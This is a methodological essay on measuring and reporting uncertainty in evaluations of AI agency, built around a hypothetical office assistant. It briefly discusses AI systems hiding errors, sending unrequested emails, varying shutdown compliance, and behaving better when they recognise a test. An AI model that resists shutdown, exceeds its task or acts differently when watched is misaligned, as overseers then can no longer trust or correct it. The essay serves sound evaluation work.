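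AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts more weight on experimental design. It recommends establishing a baseline, running a pilot study, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and reporting both failed and successful attempts. It also relates the amount of elicitation to the skill and resources of a particular kind of attacker, since an amateur won't build an elaborate scaffold. An assessor of agency could run the same experiment with the product's default configuration as the baseline and keep the baseline transcripts. If the system asked for permission in 60 of 100 baseline runs and in none after fine-tuning, the assessor would know how the product behaves for users now and how an engineer could change it.

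## How an assessment should report uncertainty about elicitation

A report on an agency indicator should first state whether its figure describes the system's default or elicited behaviour, and then how precise the figure is. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is.

Alder, a hypothetical office assistant, consists of a language model and a scaffold. Firms that buy it can write their own general instructions or keep the vendor's. The evaluators have 200 tasks that test whether Alder returns to interrupted work without a reminder. In one, Alder has to collect contact details for fifteen suppliers. After the seventh, someone messages Alder to ask which meeting room is free at three o'clock. Alder shows the indicator if it answers the message and then goes back to the suppliers without a reminder.

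### What the figure describes

Suppose the evaluators find that Alder goes back to its work in 57 per cent of cases with the vendor's instructions and settings. The average is 65 per cent with instructions that ten customer firms wrote, and the rate is 84 per cent with the best set-up the evaluators could find in three weeks.

The 57 per cent is Alder's default rate, and matters most to a firm that will install Alder and change nothing. The 65 per cent is an average over stated conditions, and estimates the rate at a randomly chosen customer firm. The 84 per cent is the highest rate found, and roughly indicates what a determined engineer could get out of Alder. A manager who mistook the 84 per cent for the default rate would expect Alder to abandon 16 per cent of interrupted jobs, when it abandons 43 per cent.

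The purpose of the assessment determines which of these should come first. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends an average for typical performance and a worst-case figure for assessing risk. For an agency indicator, the worst case is the highest rate anyone has produced if the concern is unrequested actions, or the lowest if the concern is whether Alder will finish its work.

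The evaluators also have to decide which prompts they may vary. Zhu and colleagues observe that changing the prompt can test the robustness of a model, but not of a product that includes its prompt. Alder's customers write their own instructions, so varying these is a fair test of the product. If the vendor fixed the instructions, changing them would make a different product. Zhu and colleagues also want evaluators to declare the conditions in advance and report the range of scores across them. An average of 65 per cent could come from rates between 60 and 70 per cent or between 20 and 95 per cent.

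### Error bars for one prompt

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, is then

SE = √(Var(*s*) / *N*)

where *N* is the number of tasks and Var(*s*) is the variance of their scores. For a yes-or-no indicator, Var(*s*) is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the measured rate. If Alder attempts each of the 200 tasks once and returns to its work in 57 per cent of them, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50 to 64 per cent.

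The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If the evaluators wrote five tasks about each of forty imaginary offices, results from the same office would probably resemble one another, and the 200 tasks would provide less information than 200 independent ones. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the groups of related tasks. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

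Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Suppose a model's chances of success at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent across simple true-or-false questions. At a temperature of zero, it always gets a question right if its chance was above 50 per cent and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4.

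When evaluators compare two set-ups on the same tasks, Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference in scores on each task. If each set-up has a standard error of 2.8 points and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, whereas comparing only the two averages would give 4.0.

Miller's formula has no term for the choice of instructions. It therefore suits a claim about Alder's default behaviour, which includes the vendor's prompt, but not a claim about customers in general.

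### Adding the choice of prompt

Suppose the evaluators test *P* prompts on *N* tasks, with *R* runs of each combination. The variance of the average is then

Var(average) = V(prompt)/*P* + V(task)/*N* + V(prompt×task)/(*PN*) + V(run)/(*PNR*)

V(prompt) measures how much Alder's average rate varies between firms' instructions, and V(task) measures how much it varies between tasks. V(prompt×task) is large if some instructions help only on particular tasks. V(run) measures how much the result varies when Alder repeats the same task with the same prompt. The standard error is the square root of the total.

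This formula simplifies one from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). The original also includes temperature, the choice of model and the choice of grader. Messing counts different harnesses as different prompts.

Suppose Alder's four variances are 0.0064, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.10. The first corresponds to a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between firms' instructions. The table gives the standard error for four designs and the standard error that the one-prompt formula would give.

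| Design | Trials | Actual standard error | One-prompt formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 200 tasks, 1 run each | 200 | 8.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 1 prompt, 200 tasks, 10 runs each | 2,000 | 8.4 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 prompts, 200 tasks, 1 run each | 2,000 | 3.5 points | – |
| 10 prompts, each on a different 20 of the 200 tasks | 200 | 4.2 points | – |

Running every task nine more times reduces the error by only 0.3 points, because repeated runs don't reduce the largest term, V(prompt). Spreading the same 2,000 trials over ten prompts reduces the error by more than half. Evaluators who can run only 200 trials can still divide the tasks among ten prompts and get an error of 4.2 points.

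Adding tasks makes the one-prompt formula more misleading. With 200 tasks and one run each, its 95 per cent interval would contain the true average for customers about 55 per cent of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the interval would be much narrower but still centred on the score from one firm's instructions, so it would contain the true average about 20 per cent of the time. Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. With one grading model and one prompt, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the reference value only 78 per cent of the time once the sample reached 2,000 comparisons.

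*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. When a claim concerns only the 200 tasks themselves, V(task)/*N* drops out, and the error for Alder with ten prompts falls from 3.5 to 2.6 points.

To estimate the variances, evaluators can use a mixed model, a statistical model that treats the tasks and prompts as samples and estimates how much each contributes. For yes-or-no results, a simple version is

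ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = average level + task effect + prompt effect

where *p* is the probability that Alder returns to its work. NIST applied models of this family to 22 language models on three benchmarks, though to study questions rather than prompt wording. They usually gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, at the price of more assumptions. Among other recent methods, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues' hierarchical Bayesian models, and Bowyer and colleagues' finding that the usual intervals fail on small benchmarks.

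Ten prompts give only a rough estimate of V(prompt). An observed standard deviation of 8 points is compatible with a true value between about 5.5 and 14.6. Evaluators should therefore publish the rate for each prompt as well as the average, so that readers can see whether one unusual prompt accounts for most of the spread.

### Where the prompts come from

The variance formula assumes that the prompts are a random sample from a defined population. For Alder, the evaluators could meet this assumption by drawing ten firms at random from the vendor's customer list. If there is no such list, they could write rules for acceptable paraphrases, generate several hundred, and draw from those at random.

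Evaluators often just write a few prompts themselves. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) uses three families of prompt: plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that imitate the use of retrieved documents. It treats these as a sample of the strategies in common use. That approximation is reasonable for estimating how much the choice of prompt mattered, but three families chosen by hand provide weak support for a claim about all common prompts.

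In one of Messing's examples, the result depended on whether a single prompt was included. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variance in the average score. Messing had excluded a prompt that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because all the variants had to keep the same answer format. Without that instruction, the software cut off many of the responses, and counting these as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70 per cent. The exclusion is sensible for a study of wording, but a company whose own prompt omitted the instruction would get the same bad results.

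If the prompts are not a random sample, evaluators should report each result separately with an interval for that prompt alone, state the range of results, and make no claims about other prompts. They should do the same when the prompts differ in meaning. In Google DeepMind's shutdown test, compliance was 7 per cent under one set of instructions and 100 per cent under another, and an average of 53.5 per cent would describe neither. An average is also of little use for assessing the risk from an attacker, who will choose the most harmful prompt available.

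### How consistent the behaviour is

Suppose Alder goes back to its work in 65 per cent of all runs. It might do so every time on 65 per cent of the tasks and never on the rest, or it might do so 65 per cent of the time on every task. The first pattern suggests a firm disposition that depends on the kind of task, the second a weaker one that shows up by chance. The intraclass correlation (ICC) distinguishes them:

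ICC = *B* / (*B* + *W*)

*B* is the variance between the tasks' underlying rates, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. The first pattern has an ICC of 1 and the second an ICC of 0. With one prompt and the values above, Alder's *B* is 0.12, which combines the task and prompt×task terms, and its *W* is 0.10, so its ICC is about 0.55.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) next to accuracy. They ran each of two OpenAI models with web search 64 times per question on GAIA, a set of questions that call for reasoning and tools.

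| GAIA level | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ICC | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is both more capable and more consistent than GPT-4o, but their level 3 figures don't support the claim about consistency. The published variances imply a *W* of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and about 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run. GPT-4o's ICC was low because it failed nearly every question, which left little variation between questions (*B*). An ICC is therefore easy to misread without the accuracy and *W*, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting all three.

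The result was different on FRAMES, where the answer to each question is spread over several documents. Across eight models and 50 questions, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy (77 per cent) and the lowest ICC. Its *W* was also fairly high, so it did answer the same question inconsistently.

The number of runs needed to estimate an ICC depends on the tasks. On GAIA, the estimates settled after about 8 to 16 runs per question at the first two levels and about 32 at the third. With only two runs, the estimate for GPT-4o at level 3 would have been 0.43 instead of 0.30.

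Repeated runs help less with measuring the average than with measuring consistency. For a claim about the wider set of tasks, even unlimited runs per task can only reduce the variance to the ICC times its single-run value. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Repetition could therefore cut the standard error by at most 23 per cent at an ICC of 0.59, and by under 3 per cent at 0.95. With 400 trials and one prompt, Alder's evaluators would get a standard error of 3.8 points from 100 tasks with four runs each, and 11.1 points from 10 tasks with forty runs each. They could use a few dozen tasks with many runs each to measure consistency, and a larger set with one or two runs each to measure the average.

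Repeated runs on the same task do not provide independent evidence about other tasks. One formula in Mustahsan and colleagues' paper treats them as if they did, which would give GPT-5 a standard error of 1.2 points at level 3. The paper's results table correctly uses the variation between the 26 questions, which gives an interval of 28 to 60 per cent.

### When a language model does the grading

Some indicators need a grader to interpret text, such as deciding whether a passage in a transcript amounts to a plan. If the grader is a language model, the choice of model adds to the variance. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three grading models accounted for 44 per cent of the variance of the average, while the wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than half a per cent. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) demonstrates that using more graders, rather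 than more tasks, is the only way to reduce the error from a grader's tendency to favour one system over another.

A grader may also judge the same response differently a second time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) describes an experiment that ran the same grading model twice on the same responses. The total score moved by about one point, but 21.2 per cent of the individual verdicts changed. This matters for assessing agency because evaluators often cite single transcripts as evidence. Suppose they change Alder's instructions and 25 per cent of the verdicts change. Unless they also repeat the test with the original instructions, they might attribute every changed verdict to the new instructions, when most of the changes could come from the grader.

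### When nothing happens

Evaluators also look for actions that a system hardly ever takes, such as hiding an error or emailing somebody without being asked. If Alder sends no unrequested email in 1,000 runs, its true rate may still be above zero. For a true rate of *p*, the probability of seeing nothing in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence range is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

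(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003

If an action never appears in 1,000 runs, the evaluators can report a rate below about 0.3 per cent. For other sample sizes, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*, so 100 runs without an event give a limit of about 3 per cent. Rates below these limits can still produce many cases of misconduct in a popular product. An action with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, but would occur about 100 times a day in a product that handles 100,000 requests a day.

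If all 1,000 runs used one prompt, the limit applies only to that prompt. Suppose Alder is used by thousands of firms, and one in twenty has instructions that lead Alder to send unrequested emails in half of that firm's runs. The average rate across firms is 2.5 per cent. Evaluators who pick one firm at random and run its instructions 1,000 times have a 95 per cent chance of picking harmless instructions and seeing no unrequested emails. If they pick ten firms and run each set of instructions 100 times, they still have a 60 per cent chance of missing the problem. If they pick 1,000 firms and run each set once, they should see unrequested emails in about 25 runs and are practically certain to see at least one.

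Evaluators looking for rare behaviour should spread their runs over as many relevant conditions as they can. If they use 1,000 randomly drawn sets of instructions once each and never see the behaviour, the upper limit of 0.3 per cent on its rate applies to the average across all customers.

The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every event. If it catches four in five, the limit rises to about 0.37 per cent. The system may behave better than usual because it recognises the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any remark by the model about being tested, and warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. No formula corrects for this effect, so the report has to describe how closely the test resembled ordinary use.

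### What no error bar covers

Alder's success rate was 84 per cent with the best set-up the evaluators found. More runs would measure that rate more precisely, but would not show how much higher the rate might be with a set-up they didn't try. That difference is the elicitation gap, and the standard error does not include it. The more thoroughly the evaluators searched for a better set-up without finding one, the stronger the evidence that none exists, so the report has to describe the search.

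The International Network's guidance recommends that evaluators record which settings they tried, which they discarded, what each change was meant to achieve and how it affected the result. For an agency indicator, it would also help to know the number of people who worked on the elicitation, their experience, how long they spent, the token budget, and whether they tried other scaffolds or fine-tuning.

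Readers also need to know whether the gains had levelled off. Suppose the best rate for Alder was 78 per cent after ten set-ups, 83 per cent after twenty and 84 per cent after forty. Another forty of the same kind would probably add little, but a different kind of change might add a lot. Harness changes nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, and rewording the prompt would probably never have revealed that gain. Assessors who report that gains had levelled off should therefore name the kind of change they mean and list the kinds that nobody tried.

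Trying many set-ups can also make the best result look better than it is, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If Alder's evaluators compared ten prompts on the same 20 tasks, the best prompt's measured advantage would be about 8 points too large on average. With 200 tasks, the error would be about 1 point. The International Network therefore wants evaluators to develop prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests two to five tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent of the rest for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final measurement.

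Keeping tasks back for the final measurement widens the interval. If Alder's evaluators kept back 50 of the 200 tasks and ran each five times, an 84 per cent rate would have a 95 per cent interval of about 76 to 92. Accepting a wider interval to avoid a biased figure is reasonable, and the evaluators could narrow it by writing more tasks.

An assessment of agency should also disclose whether the elicitation named the behaviour. If the instruction "finish any open jobs" raised Alder's rate to 97 per cent, the assessment should report that figure separately and quote the instruction in full, because the indicator is meant to detect initiative and the instruction told the system what to do.

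### Whether the indicator tracks agency

Measuring how often Alder goes back to its suppliers, however precisely, will not be enough to explain why it does so. Alder may keep the goal in some form while it answers the message, or the half-finished list may still be in its context window, making the eighth supplier the most probable next text.

Suppose Alder has a 90 per cent chance of passing the test if it keeps the goal, and a 60 per cent chance if it is only continuing the visible list. If the evaluators considered the two explanations equally likely beforehand, a pass raises the probability that Alder keeps the goal from 50 to 60 per cent. Measuring Alder's pass rate more precisely would hardly change that figure, but a different test could. For example, the evaluators could move the half-finished list into a closed file, so that Alder would have to reopen the file to continue.

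The report should state this uncertainty separately from the confidence interval, rather than combine the two in one number, because readers who accept the same measurement may hold different accounts of agency. On Dung's minimal standard, returning to a task after varied interruptions is close to what goal-directedness means. The same behaviour is much weaker evidence for someone asking whether Alder has desires of its own, the kind of question *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks.

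Sturgeon and colleagues report uncertainty well in HumanAgencyBench. They publish standard errors with their scores, but warn readers against treating the benchmark as an objective measure of agency. They also compare their grading model's scores with those of other models and of 468 people. This comparison can show whether the grader applies the criteria as people would, but not whether the criteria capture support for a user's agency. Messing likewise argues that a formula for measurement error can't show whether the tasks represent the property being measured, so a test can be precise even if it leaves out an important part of that property.

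### What evaluators disclose now

Published results rarely include the uncertainty that comes from prompts and scaffolds. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out the variance due to prompt wording or temperature. SWE-bench and Tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, report scores without intervals. Others, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, calculate their error only from repeated runs of the same tasks. In the GPT-5 system card, its 2025 report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI calculated intervals by resampling the attempts at each problem and acknowledged that they could be too narrow.

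Apparent differences between models can disappear when the uncertainty estimate includes variation between scaffolds. Messing reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a computer's command line, with 17 models and six scaffolds. The published intervals separated four of the sixteen pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, but no pair remained separated once Messing included the variation between scaffolds. Even without that variation, a reanalysis of a public comparison of many models using *evalci* (2026), a program that applies Miller's methods, found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

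Official guidance has begun to address elicitation, but mostly for tests of capability. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft that covers both language models and agent systems. The International Network's document builds on that draft and gives more detail on elicitation. It excludes agentic evaluations and measurements of propensity from its scope, although it states that many of its practices also apply to agentic tests. Recording discarded settings and holding back tasks would help an assessment of agency, but evaluators would have to decide for themselves how to separate default from elicited behaviour.

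### A model report

A report on Alder could fit on one page. All the details are invented, and the intervals are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Alder 2.1 with the vendor's scaffold, on the vendor's servers, September 2026; temperature 0.7 throughout |
| Indicator | Alder returns to interrupted work without a reminder; 200 office tasks |
| Default behaviour | 57% (51 to 63) with the vendor's instructions; five runs per task; ICC 0.55 |
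| Average over stated conditions | 65% (58 to 72) with the instructions of ten firms drawn at random from 3,000 customers; one run per task; rates for single firms from 52% to 78% |
| Strongest behaviour found | 84% (76 to 92) on 50 tasks kept back from tuning; five runs per task; instructions asked for a work log but did not mention interruptions |
| Behaviour named in the prompt | 97% with "finish any open jobs"; evidence that Alder can resume work, not that it does so unasked |
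| Search effort | Two engineers, three weeks, 40 set-ups; gains from rewording had levelled off; no fine-tuning, no other scaffold |
| Rare behaviour | No unrequested emails in 1,000 runs, each with a different firm's instructions; average rate across customers below 0.3% |
| Grading | A program checked the files and the email log; two people read 100 transcripts and agreed with it on 97 |
| Link to agency | With the half-finished work in a closed file, the default rate fell from 57% to 31%. Alder seems to keep some goals through an interruption, but much of the headline rate depends on visible unfinished work. The test did not examine whether Alder sets goals of its own or has desires. |
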